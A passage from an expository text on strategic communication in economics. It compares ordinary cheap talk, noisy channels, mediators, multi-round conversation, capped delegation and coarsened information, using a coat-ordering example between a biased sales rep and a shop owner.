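An expert may also add the randomness himself. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) gives examples in which talk conveys something only because the expert randomises between messages, and in which randomising is his best choice.

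Related effects appear outside cheap talk. Rick (2013), in *The Benefits of Miscommunication*, extends the analysis to messages that are costly or verifiable, and finds that errors can help there too, if conveying the full truth is costly or impossible and part of it is still worth having. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study a university or bank that approves applicants on the basis of a test. If the test is already precise, making it more precise leaves the institution worse off, because unqualified applicants become more confident that cramming will get them approved and put in more effort. Noise helps here only by making faking less worthwhile. It cannot bring the two sides' wishes closer together, as it does for the owner and a rep with low demand, because an applicant always wants approval. The problem disappears if the institution can commit to a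 pass mark in advance.

### When both want the same thing

If the rep has no bias, noise only does harm. The owner would learn demand exactly over a perfect channel, so the strategic effect has nothing to improve.

Even here, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium once the channel is unreliable, although neither party wants to mislead the other. Suppose the rep reports the true figure and errors are spread evenly over all figures. The owner knows that any report may be an error, so she adjusts it towards 500. The rep, who wants her to get it right, then overstates high figures and understates low ones to compensate.

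Blume and colleagues avoid this problem with a sparse code. The rep uses such a small part of the available messages that a random error almost never produces one of them. The owner can then recognise errors, order 500 when one occurs, and trust every other message. Her loss is ε/12, or 0.0007 with one error in 126, and no code can do better.

The code needs many spare messages. With only eleven messages for eleven equally likely, evenly spaced levels of demand, the rep cannot convey the exact level if the error rate exceeds one in nine. With enough extra messages, he can convey it at any error rate below 100%, except when an error occurs.

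All of this assumes the parties know how noisy the channel is. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) also looks at parties with common interests, but makes the noise level uncertain. The listener then responds too weakly to what she hears.

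## The case for a mediator who garbles the report

A channel that drops one letter in 126 drops high and low reports at the same rate, but a mediator can treat them differently. If the rep tells a mediator in confidence how many coats will sell, the mediator can pass on low figures faithfully, blur high ones, or follow any other rule the two sides agreed on beforehand. Despite this flexibility, a mediator is no more powerful than a noisy channel in the standard example, although it can be in other games.

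The general theory comes from Myerson in 1982 and Forges in 1986. The mediator announces a rule that gives the probability of each recommendation after each report. The result is a communication equilibrium if the rule is incentive compatible, which takes two conditions:

- Honesty: in every state, the expert expects to do at least as well by reporting the truth as by reporting anything else.
- Obedience: after every recommendation, the decision-maker expects to do at least as well by following it as by taking any other action.

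With squared losses, obedience means that each recommended action must equal the average of the states in which the mediator recommends it.

By the revelation principle, more elaborate arrangements, with codes, lies or many rounds of messages, cannot achieve more than a mediator who asks for the truth and recommends an action. He can play out both parties' moves in the elaborate arrangement himself and recommend the action it would have led to. Neither party would gain by lying to him or ignoring him.

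### Why the mediator has to randomise

Suppose the mediator's rule leaves nothing to chance. The rep then knows exactly what each report will make the mediator say, so he could say it to the owner himself. She would draw the same conclusion and place the same order. A mediator who only relays or censors can therefore achieve nothing beyond ordinary talk, as Goltsman and colleagues point out. (This depends on there being only one informed party. With two, a mediator could censor one report in the light of the other, which neither party could do alone.)

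The rep can't supply the randomness himself, because he will randomise between two messages only if he likes their consequences equally. Otherwise he would always send the better one. The mediator can randomise even when the rep prefers one outcome to the other. In the equilibrium with a faulty channel, a rep who sees demand of 900 occasionally ends up with an order of 100, which he would never choose. He accepts this risk because every other report carries it too.

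This point holds beyond the coat example. *Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) cites a proof by Kamenica and Lin that, leaving aside exceptional cases, a mediator improves on ordinary talk exactly when the expert values the mediator's ability to randomise.

### The most any mediator can achieve

A mediator could choose from infinitely many rules, but Goltsman and colleagues found a limit that applies to all of them. Their argument expresses honesty as one equation and obedience as another.

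Write a for the recommended action, L for the decision-maker's loss and K for the expert's expected loss, averaged over states.

Obedience comes first. Each action is the average of the states behind it, so E[a] = 1/2 and E[a²] = E[aθ]. Since E[θ²] = 1/3, expanding the square gives

L = E[a²] − 2E[aθ] + E[θ²] = 1/3 − E[aθ]

As in ordinary talk, the action is right on average and the expert bears his bias in full:

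K = L + b²

To see what honest reporting requires, let K(θ) be the expert's expected loss in state θ, and let m(θ) be the average recommendation after he reports θ. If the state rises slightly and he keeps sending the same report, his loss changes at the rate 2(θ + b − m(θ)). Slightly adjusting the report as well has no first-order effect, because the honest report was already his best. K(θ) must therefore change at this rate.

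Any change in the loss at state t carries over to every state above t, and those states make up a share 1 − t of the total. Averaging over all states gives

K = K(0) + 2∫₀¹ (1 − t)(t + b − m(t)) dt

Working out the integral, with E[a] = 1/2 and E[aθ] = 1/3 − L, leaves

K = K(0) + b − 2L

For a given K(0), honesty makes the expert's loss rise as the decision-maker's falls, while obedience makes the two fall together. Only one value of L satisfies both equations:

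L = b(1 − b)/3 + K(0)/3

A squared error can't be negative, so K(0) is at least zero and no mediator can get the loss below b(1 − b)/3. If the bias is 100 coats (b = 0.1) and K(0) is zero, obedience gives K = L + 0.01 and honesty gives K = 0.1 − 2L, so L = 0.03.

The only feature of the rule that still matters is how it treats an expert in the lowest state. Goltsman and colleagues compare this to the revenue equivalence theorem for auctions, under which two auction formats raise the same revenue if they allocate the goods in the same way and leave a bidder with the lowest possible valuation equally well off. Even less matters here, because obedience already determines the counterpart of the allocation. The formula for front-loading in the previous section is the special case in which an expert in the lowest state gets one action for certain.

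Ordinary talk also satisfies both conditions, so the formula shows how far short of the limit it falls. If the best equilibrium has N cells, the shortfall is

N²(b − 1/(2N²))²/3

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes this gap as a series of scallops, one for each number of cells. The gap is zero only at the biases where noise cannot help, and is largest at a bias of 1/4.

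### A rule that reaches the limit

To reach the limit, the mediator must ensure that a rep with no demand gets exactly the order he wants. For a bias of 100 coats, the optimal rule of Goltsman and colleagues does this with the same three cells as the faulty channel and the same orders of 100, 180 and 660. One time in 126, the mediator recommends 100 whatever the report. The best possible mediator therefore has the same effect as a courier who loses one letter in 126, except that the owner hears "order 100" instead of nothing.

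With one expert, a mediator is equivalent to a noisy channel, provided the channel can have any pattern of errors. The mediator follows a rule that turns the expert's reports into random recommendations, and such a rule is itself a noisy channel. Wolitzky accordingly describes mediation as designing a system that adds noise to the expert's message.

It is more surprising that such a crude channel is enough, since the courier applies one error rate to every letter, whereas the mediator could use a different lottery for every report. One rate suffices because only K(0) matters, and adjusting that rate can bring K(0) to zero. This result holds in the standard example and close variants of it. Goltsman and colleagues extend their formula, and a rule of the same form, to distributions of the state with a linear hazard rate, but there is no general guarantee.

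The optimal rule isn't unique either, because any honest and obedient rule that gives the lowest expert his ideal action does equally well. If two rules qualify, so does a mixture in which the mediator secretly tosses a coin to choose between them.

The lowest loss a mediator can achieve rises with the bias at a decreasing rate, so it helps if both sides know the bias before they communicate. Suppose this season's commission is equally likely to leave the rep with no bias or with a bias of 200 coats, and neither side yet knows which. If they communicate now, they behave as though the bias were 100, and a mediator can reduce the loss to 0.0300. If the company announces the commission first, the loss is equally likely to be zero or 0.0533, an average of 0.0267. Jain and Roy prove that with an optimal mediator it is always best to reveal the conflict fully. In ordinary talk it often isn't, because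 a small change in the bias can leave the expert with one fewer message to use. In about four in ten of the ordinary-talk cases they computed, the best announcement was deliberately vague.

### Two rounds of conversation

The two parties can sometimes reach the same limit without a mediator by talking for longer. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, showed how to do this with a random draw that neither side controls.

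The draw is called a jointly controlled lottery. The owner and the rep each name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. If either chooses at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other does, so neither can change the odds alone. Suppose they agree to continue the conversation if the remainder is between 0 and 4, which has probability 5/9, and to stop otherwise.

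Wolitzky works through an example in which the bias is 100 coats. The rep first says whether demand is above or below 200. Then they hold the lottery. If he said "above" and the conversation continues, he also says whether demand is above 400.

| Demand | Order if the conversation continues | Order if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 to 400 | 300 | 600 |
| 400 or more | 700 | 600 |

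A rep with demand of 190 wants an order of 290, so he would be very happy with 300. To have a chance of getting 300, he must claim that demand is above 200, which carries a 4/9 chance that the conversation stops and the owner orders 600. He prefers to tell the truth and accept 100. At a demand of exactly 200, he wants 300 and is indifferent between the two options. An order of 100 is 200 coats too few, while the gamble gives him either exactly what he wants or 300 coats too many, and both have the same expected squared error.

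The owner's loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best mediator. The formula gives the same loss in both cases because a rep with no demand is certain to get his ideal order of 100.

The two sides have to control the lottery jointly because either would rig it if they controlled it alone. The owner always wants the conversation to continue because she learns more. A rep with demand of 450 wants an order of 550, so he would rather stop and get 600 than continue and get 700. The rep must also make his opening claim before he knows the lottery's result, or no risk would deter him from exaggerating.

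### Why larger biases break it

This works for biases up to 1/8. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases above 1/8 and up to 1/2, no conversation with a fixed maximum length can match the mediator.

Reaching the limit requires the lowest expert to get the action b for certain. In a conversation, the experts who get that action must be exactly those between state 0 and some cut. The decision-maker's action is the average state in that range, so for the action to be b, the cut must be at 2b.

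With a bias of 200 coats, every rep with demand under 400 would therefore get an order of 200. A rep with demand just below 400 wants nearly 600, so he would be almost 400 coats short. If he claims that demand is higher, he can steer the conversation, however long it lasts, so that the owner orders between 400 and 700. Even 700 is only about 100 more than he wants, so he prefers to lie.

With a bias of 100 coats, a rep whose demand is at the cut of 200 wants an order of 300. If he reports truthfully, he gets 200 too few, but if he lies, he could get 600, which is 300 too many. In general, the worst order he risks by lying is 1/2 − 2b above his ideal, while honesty leaves him 2b below it. The threat is large enough to deter a lie only if 1/2 − 2b is at least 2b, which means b ≤ 1/8.

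A mediator avoids the problem because he can recommend the low order after a high report without the owner knowing that the report was high. In a conversation the lottery is public, so the owner always knows whether a low order follows from a claim of low demand. With a bias of 200 coats and a stray low recommendation one time in 16, the low cell need only extend to 200, half as far as in a conversation. The ignorant reps in the previous section had the same effect.

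Talk still helps at these biases. For b between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), Krishna and Morgan found an equilibrium in which the expert first says whether the state is in the middle of the range or at one of the extremes. If it is in the middle, the conversation ends. Otherwise, a lottery decides whether he may say which extreme.

Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) show in *Straight Talk* that more rounds of conversation reduce the owner's loss further. They give a three-round example for a bias of 250 coats, where a single message conveys nothing. If demand is between 78 and 970, the rep says so and the owner orders 524. Otherwise, the conversation breaks off 54% of the time and the owner orders about 302. The rest of the time, the rep reveals over two more rounds whether demand is very low or very high. The owner's loss is about 0.070, compared with 0.0833 for a single message and 0.0625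 for a mediator.

Chen and colleagues study only conversations in which, at each stage, at least one of the expert's two messages ends the talk. In these conversations, each additional round improves the best outcome, but no informative communication is possible when the bias b exceeds 1/√8. In the simplest case, the middle range expands as the bias grows until it covers almost everything. The conversation must then break off with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²), which reaches 1 at b = 1/√8.

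| Bias b | One message | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/8 | Reaches the mediator's limit only at isolated biases | Reaches it in two rounds |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | Conveys something | Does better, but falls short of the limit |
| 1/4 to 0.354 | Conveys nothing | Conveys something |
| 0.354 to 1/2 | Conveys nothing | No informative equilibrium known |
| Above 1/2 | Conveys nothing | Conveys nothing, and neither does a mediator |

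At a bias of exactly 1/8, one message is enough to match the mediator. Nobody has settled whether a conversation with no fixed limit on its length could do so above 1/8. The case for a mediator in the standard example therefore rests on biases between 1/8 and 1/2. Below 1/8, two people who can speak at the same time don't need one.

### When the expert wants the same thing in every state

The rep wants a bigger order when demand is higher, but many experts want the same thing whatever the facts are. A seller wants sales, for example, and a lobbyist wants a favourable policy. Corrao and Dai (2026) study experts of this kind in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, with a mediator who works in the expert's interest but cannot check what the expert reports.

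In one of their examples, a seller on an online platform has a laptop that suits either designers or gamers, and only the seller knows which. There are three potential buyers, two designers and one gamer, and each will buy if the probability that the laptop suits her is at least 1/3. The probability that it suits gamers is 1/4. With no further information, the designers buy and the gamer doesn't, so the seller makes two sales.

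If buyers thought the probability was 1/3, all three would buy. The seller can't take advantage of this through ordinary talk, because he would send whichever message sold more, whichever kind of laptop he had. With these numbers, he can never average more than two sales that way.

The platform can do better by committing to the following rule:

| Seller's report | What the platform announces | Average sales |
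|---|---|---|
| Gaming laptop | "Could suit either" 3/4 of the time, "for gamers" 1/4 | 2.5 |
| Design laptop | "Could suit either" half the time, "for designers" half | 2.5 |

After the message "could suit either", the probability of a gaming laptop is exactly 1/3 and everyone buys. The message "for designers" brings two sales, and "for gamers" brings only one. Either report from the seller leads to 2.5 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. A channel with the same error rate for every message couldn't produce this pattern, because the two reports have to get through clearly at different rates.

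Under ordinary talk, every message the seller uses must bring him the same payoff, whereas with a mediator only his average payoff from each report has to be the same. Corrao and Dai show that this weaker condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the seller's payoff and the buyers' belief. The payoff may vary with the belief, as long as it isn't systematically higher when buyers lean one way.

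It follows that, for almost every initial belief in games with finitely many actions, a mediator helps if and only if, in some direction from that belief, there is a nearby belief that gives the expert more than ordinary talk does and another beyond it that gives him less. In the example, the nearby belief is 1/3, which yields three sales, and the one beyond it is 1, which yields one sale. The worse outcome keeps the seller honest, and the platform needs it only one time in 16 because a belief further away counts for more in the covariance.

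If the initial probability of a gaming laptop is 3/4, no such pair exists. Only the gamer buys. Some beliefs would bring more sales, but none would bring fewer than one, so there is no worse outcome to discourage lying and the platform can't improve on ordinary talk.

The same reasoning applies to a lobbyist who wants a more ambitious policy and faces a policymaker who keeps the status quo unless she is confident which policy fits. Except at borderline beliefs, an intermediary helps the lobbyist exactly when he can't get at least his second-favourite policy by talking to her directly. As choosing the wrong policy becomes more harmful, the policymaker demands more confidence, and an intermediary helps for a wider range of initial beliefs.

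A mediator who helps this kind of expert may not do what is best for the listener. In the laptop example, the buyers' total surplus rises from 0.83 with no information to 0.92 under the platform's rule. Ordinary talk has another equilibrium that would give them 0.96, still with two sales on average. In the standard example this conflict can't arise, because both sides rank all honest and obedient rules in the same order.

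If the platform could inspect the laptop itself, average sales would be 2.75. Corrao and Dai also prove that whenever inspection would improve on ordinary talk, a mediator who relies on the expert's word achieves less than inspection could. They show by example that this can fail when the expert's wishes depend on the state.

They describe a 2021 paper by Salamanca as the closest to their own. Salamanca allows the expert's wishes to depend on the state, but covers only games with finitely many states and actions. The main result is a duality theorem, which pairs the search for the best mediation rule with a second optimisation problem that has the same value. A solution to the second problem can certify that a proposed rule is best. Salamanca also gives an example with two states in which a mediator helps but inspection would help more.

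Whitmeyer and Zhang study experts who can show the mediator evidence. If every type of expert can prove who he is, and all types want the same thing, the gap closes and the mediator can do everything that inspection would allow. In the laptop example, the seller would submit a test result that only his kind of laptop could produce, and the platform would blur it as it would have blurred its own inspection. A seller who submitted nothing would get the least favourable announcement. But if even one type has no proof that other types couldn't also produce, then for some decision-makers the mediator does no better than showing the evidence directly.

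### When everyone has information and a decision to make

In all these cases one party reports and the other acts. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) considers players who do both. Its main example is competing firms that each have private information and set their own prices. A trade association or pricing software collects their reports and recommends a price to each.

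A firm can now cheat twice, by lying in its report and then ignoring the recommendation. In the model, the value of sending a report depends on how it affects rivals' prices, which every firm wants to push up, and on how much the firm's recommendation will reveal about those prices. A mediator can therefore make up for a report's unfavorable effect on rivals' prices by giving the firm a more informative recommendation.

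Whether this works depends on what the firms know. Suppose each firm knows only its own production cost. A high-cost firm charges more, and firms raise their prices when their rivals do, so they will obey the mediator only if a high-cost report leads to higher rival prices. But a low-cost firm benefits more from high rival prices, because it earns a bigger margin on each customer it wins from its rivals. Firms will therefore report honestly only if a low-cost report leads to higher rival prices. Both conditions can hold only if the reports have no effect, so no mediator can get the firms to share any information, however their costs are distributed.

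If each firm instead knows the strength of its own demand, a firm with strong demand both wants to charge a high price and gains most from high prices elsewhere. The mediator can ask each firm whether its demand is high or low. When every firm says "low", he sometimes announces this. In all other cases, he sends the same uninformative message. A firm that reports low demand gives up some of its influence on rivals' prices but gets a chance to learn what they will charge.

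This exchange attracts a firm only if its demand is low enough. With two firms, no production costs, and a rival's price that affects a firm's demand half as much as the firm's own price does, the lowest possible demand must be less than a fifth of the average. Communication breaks down in a booming market, where even the weakest firm earns a good margin.

Dai and Merotto show that simultaneous public announcements convey nothing as long as prices exceed cost. A firm hears its rivals' announcements whatever it says itself, so the announcements cannot reward it with better information for admitting to weak demand. The mediator can offer that reward because he controls both what each firm learns and what its rivals do.

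## The case for a decision rule fixed in advance

In every arrangement so far, the owner could order whatever she liked after receiving a message or recommendation. Under arbitration, she must place the order that a rule fixed in advance assigns to the rep's report.

She gains because the rep no longer has to worry about how she will use what he tells her. With a bias of 100 coats, the best rule reduces her loss from 0.0308 under ordinary talk to 0.0087.

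### A rule is a menu

If the rule contains no lotteries, the rep can work out which order each report leads to. He will send whichever report gets him the order he likes best, so the owner would get the same result by giving him a list of the orders the rule can produce and letting him choose. She can also turn any list into a rule by promising to place whichever listed order suits the rep best given his report. Arbitration without lotteries is therefore equivalent to delegating the decision within limits.

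Bengt Holmström made this point in 1977 and 1984, in the work that founded the theory of delegation. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, credit him with proving that a best menu exists, but not with describing it in general. Melumad and Shibano found the best menu for the uniform case in 1991. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best menu much more generally and applied the result to regulating a monopolist with private information and to the rules of legislatures.

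### Any order up to a cap

In the standard example, the best rule lets the expert choose any action up to 1 − b. With a bias of 100 coats, the rep can choose any order up to 900. He gets the order he wants when demand is below 800, and an order of 900 otherwise.

The owner doesn't restrict the smaller orders, even though the rep always chooses 100 coats too many, because banning some of them would increase her squared errors overall. Suppose she bans orders between 400 and 600. A rep with demand of 340 wants 440 and now settles for 400, so the excess falls from 100 coats to 60. But a rep with demand of 460 wants 560 and now takes 600, so the excess rises from 100 to 140. The squared errors in these two cases add up to 23,200, compared with 20,000 without the ban. Every demand affected by the ban can be paired with another in this way, and the squared errors in each pair add up to more than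 before.

A cap works better than a gap because the rep has no larger order to escape to. If the cap is c, it binds when the state is above c − b. A single action has to serve all those states, so the best choice is their average:

c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b

The loss has two parts. Below 1 − 2b, the action is always b too high, so the squared error is b². The remaining states form an interval of length 2b with the action at its midpoint, so the average squared error there is (2b)²/12. Weighting each part by its probability gives

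loss = (1 − 2b)b² + 2b × (2b)²/12 = b² − 4b³/3

At b = 1/10 this is 0.0087, compared with b² = 0.0100 if the expert can choose any action. The cap helps little here because it binds in only a fifth of seasons, but it matters more as the bias grows.

| Bias b | Ordinary talk | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
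| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is 500 coats, the cap is also 500. Even a rep with no demand wants that many, so every rep hits the cap and the owner learns nothing useful.

The best menu depends on how likely each state is. In the example of the banned orders, the ban would be worthwhile for that pair of demands if a demand of 340 were more than one and a half times as common as a demand of 460. Alonso and Matouschek give a general condition. Let F(θ) be the probability that the state is below θ, and f(θ) its density. A cap with no gaps is optimal if F(θ) + b f(θ) rises throughout the range. This always holds for the uniform distribution, and for any smooth distribution if the bias is small enough. If the expression falls throughout,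 the decision-maker should ignore the expert and choose the average state. With a truncated exponential distribution, for example, she should use a cap when the bias is below the distribution's scale parameter and ignore the expert when it is above.

A gap in the menu can also help when learning the state takes effort. A rep who skips his survey expects demand of 500 and wants an order of 600. If the menu leaves out orders around 600, skipping the survey becomes less attractive. Ball and Gao (2024) find that the best menu can combine such a gap with a cap, unless the cap is already low enough to rule out the uninformed expert's favourite action.

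### Handing over the decision completely

Letting the expert decide is simpler than setting a cap, which someone has to enforce. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) ranks full delegation above asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large, and the standard example shows why. When ordinary talk has N ≥ 2 cells, their unequal lengths alone add b²(N² − 1)/3 to the loss. This is at least b², the entire loss from full delegation, so delegation is better whenever talk conveys anything. When talk conveys nothing, the loss is 1/12, and delegation is still better if b² is smaller than that, which means a bias below about 289 coats.

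Dessein also finds that the decision-maker usually does worse if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict is extreme. A veto protects her from bad proposals, but a rep who might be overruled has to shape his proposals to get them approved, so she learns less about demand from them. In some cases she does best by giving the decision to an intermediary instead.

### Why lotteries don't help

A binding rule can improve on ordinary talk without randomising, which a mediator cannot do. Lotteries might still help by making exaggeration risky. The owner could then set the average order below what the rep wants without giving him a reason to lie.

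Goltsman and colleagues show that this costs more than it gains. With squared losses, an expert in state θ who sends a report leading to an average action m and a variance v expects a loss of

v + (m − θ − b)²

Now take the capped rule and lower the average action by a small amount δ in every state up to some point t below the cap. The decision-maker's average error in those states falls from b to b − δ. Her gain is

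tb² − t(b − δ)² = (2b − δ)δt

But the expert now gets an average action δ below his ideal, and he can correct this by overstating the state by δ. To deter him, the variance must rise with the report at the rate 2δ, reaching 2δt at the top of the altered range. It can't fall back after that, because an expert just below t would then slightly overstate the state to escape the risk. The variance averages δt over the first t states and is at least 2δt over the other 1 − t, so it costs the decision-maker at least

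t × δt + (1 − t) × 2δt = (2 − t)δt

This exceeds the gain whenever b is at most 1/2, because 2b is then at most 1 and 2 − t is greater than 1.

Suppose the bias is 100 coats and the owner lowers the average order by 10 coats whenever demand is below 500. She gains 0.00095 from orders closer to demand but loses 0.0075 from the variance, almost eight times as much. Most of that loss comes from seasons with demand above 500, when the average order hasn't improved. This calculation covers only one kind of change, but Goltsman and colleagues prove that no random rule can beat the cap.

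Working separately, Kovac and Mylovanov (2009), in *Stochastic mechanisms in settings without monetary transfers*, extended the result beyond the uniform distribution. They require quadratic payoffs and a regularity condition on the bias and the distribution of the expert's information. Quadratic payoffs matter because they make variance hurt both parties equally. An owner who minded risk much less than the rep could use variance to punish the rep while losing little. Their 2006 working paper gives an example in which random rules do strictly better than any fixed menu and can come as close as desired to the first-best outcome.

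### What the owner pays and the rep gains

To keep the rep honest, the owner must order 100 coats too many whenever demand is below 800, which happens in four seasons out of five, even though she can work out demand exactly from his choice. The rule makes no difference to her order only when he chooses the cap of 900. She can then infer only that demand is between 800 and 1,000, and she would order 900 anyway.

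The rep does even better than the owner. He loses nothing when demand is below 800, and his expected loss over all states is 8b³/3, or 0.0027. Under ordinary talk, his expected loss was 0.0408, higher than the owner's.

His loss no longer exceeds hers by b², because the order is now above expected demand on average. In general,

expert's loss = decision-maker's loss + b² − 2b × (average excess of the action over the state)

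Under the cap, the average excess is 80 coats, or 0.08. The rep's loss is therefore 0.0087 + 0.0100 − 0.0160, which gives 0.0027 again.

Both parties prefer the capped rule to ordinary talk, but they disagree about the cap. It raises the rep's loss from zero to 8b³/3 and lowers the owner's by only half that amount, so the best rule for her doesn't minimize their combined loss. They would have to bargain over the rule.

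### Promises that bind only in part

An owner may be able to keep small promises but not large ones. Alonso and Matouschek measure commitment power by q, the furthest the owner can be trusted to depart from the action she would choose after hearing the report. Under the best cap, she never has to depart by more than b, so an owner who can be trusted to order 100 coats too many does as well as one who can be trusted to keep any promise.

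If q is below b, the expert will not reveal the exact state anywhere in the range, and the best arrangement is a menu with a limited number of actions. A small amount of commitment still helps. Under ordinary talk, each cell must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the decision-maker commits to adding a fixed amount q to each action, the expert has less reason to exaggerate, and the difference in length shrinks to 4b − 4q.

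Suppose the owner can be trusted to add 50 coats to each order. With a bias of 100 coats, there is now room for three cells:

| Demand | Average demand | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Under 133 | 67 | 117 |
| 133 to 467 | 300 | 350 |
| 467 or more | 733 | 783 |

The extra coats add 0.0025 to her loss, but the rep's reports are so much more informative that her total loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0184.

Alternatively, the owner may be able to rule out some orders but not to promise how she will choose among the rest. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study this case in *Optimal limited authority for principal*. One of their examples is a university that allows only two outcomes at the end of a probationary period, tenure or dismissal, but doesn't promise to follow the department's recommendation. A company might do the same with software that blocks certain transactions.

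Ruling out some orders helps the owner even when she starts from the best equilibrium of ordinary talk, with orders of 150 and 650. Suppose the supplier will accept only orders of 150 or 670. The extra 20 coats leave the owner only slightly worse off, because 650 was already the best order for the upper cell. But the rep finds the larger order less attractive, so the cut moves from 300 to 310. When demand is 305, the rep now accepts an order of 150, which is much closer to what the owner wants.

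The formulas of Kolotilin and colleagues give a best menu of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 when the bias is 100 coats. A rep with demand between 100 and 300 asks for 300. The owner would like to order 200, the average for that range, but the supplier won't accept it. Since 100 and 300 are equally far from 200, she has no reason to overrule him. Her loss is 0.0113, slightly more than the 0.0100 she would lose by letting the rep decide.

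With squared losses, a restricted menu is better for the owner than full delegation when the bias is above about 197 coats. At a bias of 250 coats, where ordinary talk gives her no information, allowing only orders of about 312 and 688 reduces her loss from 0.0833 to 0.0482, compared with 0.0625 under full delegation. The menu also compares better when she minds large errors less, because it produces a mixture of small and large errors, while full delegation always produces an error equal to the bias. If she is close enough to risk neutral, the menu is better at any bias below 500 coats.

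A longer menu isn't always better. With a bias of 120 coats, the owner can offer five options, but she will go along with the rep's choice only if they are 20, 260, 500, 740 and 980. He would ask for 20 only when demand is below 20, so the lowest option is almost useless, and her loss is 0.0184. With four options, at about 149, 371, 629 and 851, her loss is 0.0156.

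## Which device leaves the decision-maker best off

Here is the owner's loss under the best version of each device, at three levels of bias:

| Device | b = 0.10 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary talk) | 0.0308 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Noisy channel or mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0625 | 0.0700 |
| Binding rule (a cap) | 0.0087 | 0.0417 | 0.0540 |
| Coarsening | 0.0033 | 0.0208 | 0.0833 |

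When the expert's bias is 100 coats, noise or a mediator removes about 3% of the decision-maker's loss under ordinary talk. The cap removes 72%, and a vaguer survey removes 89%. When the bias is 300 coats, the vaguer survey doesn't reduce the loss at all, and the cap is best.

In every game, a binding rule can do anything a mediator can, and a mediator can do anything talk can, so the order of these three is fixed. Coarsening has no fixed place in the ranking because it changes what the expert knows, while the other devices leave the expert fully informed.

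In the standard example, Jain and Roy put the gap between the loss under the best mediator and the loss under the best binding rule, a cap, at b(1 − 2b)²/3. It is widest at b = 1/6, where the loss is 0.0463 with the mediator and 0.0216 with the cap. They explain the gap by how much loss a small conflict causes. When b is small, the loss is about b/3 with a mediator but only about b² with a cap, so the first few coats of bias add much more loss with a mediator. At a bias of 10 coats, the owner loses 0.0033 with the best mediator and 0.0001 with the cap.

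Coarsening beats the cap at every bias up to 250 coats, even if the survey uses only equal cells. Their losses are closest just above 167 coats, where three equal cells no longer fit and two cells leave a loss of 0.0208, against 0.0216 for the cap. Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, says his 2010 paper also found that limiting the expert's information helps the decision-maker more than delegation to, or mediation with, a fully informed expert.

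Unlike the shop, the rep would choose the cap, because at a bias of 100 coats his expected loss is 0.0027 under the cap and 0.0133 with the survey. The cap also gives the lower combined loss, 0.0113 against 0.0167, so a supplier and a shop that could compensate each other would choose it.

The owner and the rep would both do better than with the survey if the rep could bind himself to tell the truth, a case Goltsman and colleagues consider briefly. The owner would order exactly what she could sell and lose nothing, and the rep would lose b², or 0.0100.

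### Why coarsening gets below the mediator's limit

No mediator can reduce the loss below 0.0300 at a bias of 100 coats. The survey reduces it to 0.0033 without requiring the owner to make any promises.

Suppose a mediator tried to copy the survey by asking the rep for the exact demand and telling the owner only which fifth of the range it falls in. The owner would be willing to follow the mediator's recommendations of 100, 300, 500, 700 or 900. But a rep who knows that demand is 150 wants an order of 250, which is closer to 300 than to 100, so he reports a figure above 200. Reps would exaggerate in the same way in the upper half of each of the four lowest fifths, or 40% of all levels of demand. The mediator needs a rule that prevents all these lies.

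A rep who has seen only the survey can't tell whether he is one of those who would gain, so he has no reason to lie. Lyu and Suen explain that with a mediator, honesty has to suit every type of expert who knows the state perfectly, while with a designed survey it only has to suit an expert who knows the survey's result.

The survey is not bound by the mediator's limit because it satisfies only one of the two equations behind that limit. Obedience required the expert's loss to equal the decision-maker's plus b², which holds under the survey: 0.0133 = 0.0033 + 0.0100. Honesty in every state required the expert's loss to equal K(0) + b − 2L. Under the survey, K(0) is zero because a rep with no demand gets the order of 100 that he wants, so this equation would put his loss at 0.0933, seven times the true figure. The equation fails because the survey does not require the rep to be honest about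 each state separately.

A binding rule does the opposite by removing the obedience requirement and keeping the requirement of honesty in every state. At biases up to 250 coats, the owner gains more from removing the honesty requirement than from removing the obedience requirement.

### What changes at a bias of 250 coats

When b is above 1/4, no survey design helps the owner. Honest reporting requires the average states behind any two messages to be at least 2b apart, but two signals about a uniform state can't have averages more than 1/2 apart.

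To see why, suppose that the low signal occurs with probability p. Its average is lowest when it covers exactly the bottom of the range, from 0 to p, which gives p/2. The high signal then covers the rest and averages (1 + p)/2, so the difference is 1/2 whatever p is. A survey that mixes up high and low states brings the averages closer together. Adding more signals doesn't help. If the lowest signal's average were 2b below the next one, it would be at least 2b below the average of all the other signals combined, and that difference can't exceed 1/2.

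A survey that shows which half of the range demand is in works only up to a bias of 250 coats. Average demand is 250 coats in the lower half and 750 in the upper half. At a bias of exactly 250, the owner loses half as much with the survey as she would under the best cap. If the bias is one coat larger, her loss with the survey jumps from 0.0208 to 0.0833, while her losses with the mediator and the cap each rise by less than 0.0003.

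Precise knowledge becomes useful at these higher biases. With a bias of 300 coats, a rep who knows that demand is nil wants an order of 300, well below the 500 that an uninformed owner would place. He is willing to admit that demand is low if the admission doesn't cut the order too far, and noise, a mediator or a cap can each limit the cut. A rep who learns from the survey only that demand is in the lower half expects 250 and wants 550, so he prefers 500 to anything lower and has no reason to admit that demand is low, even when it is nil.

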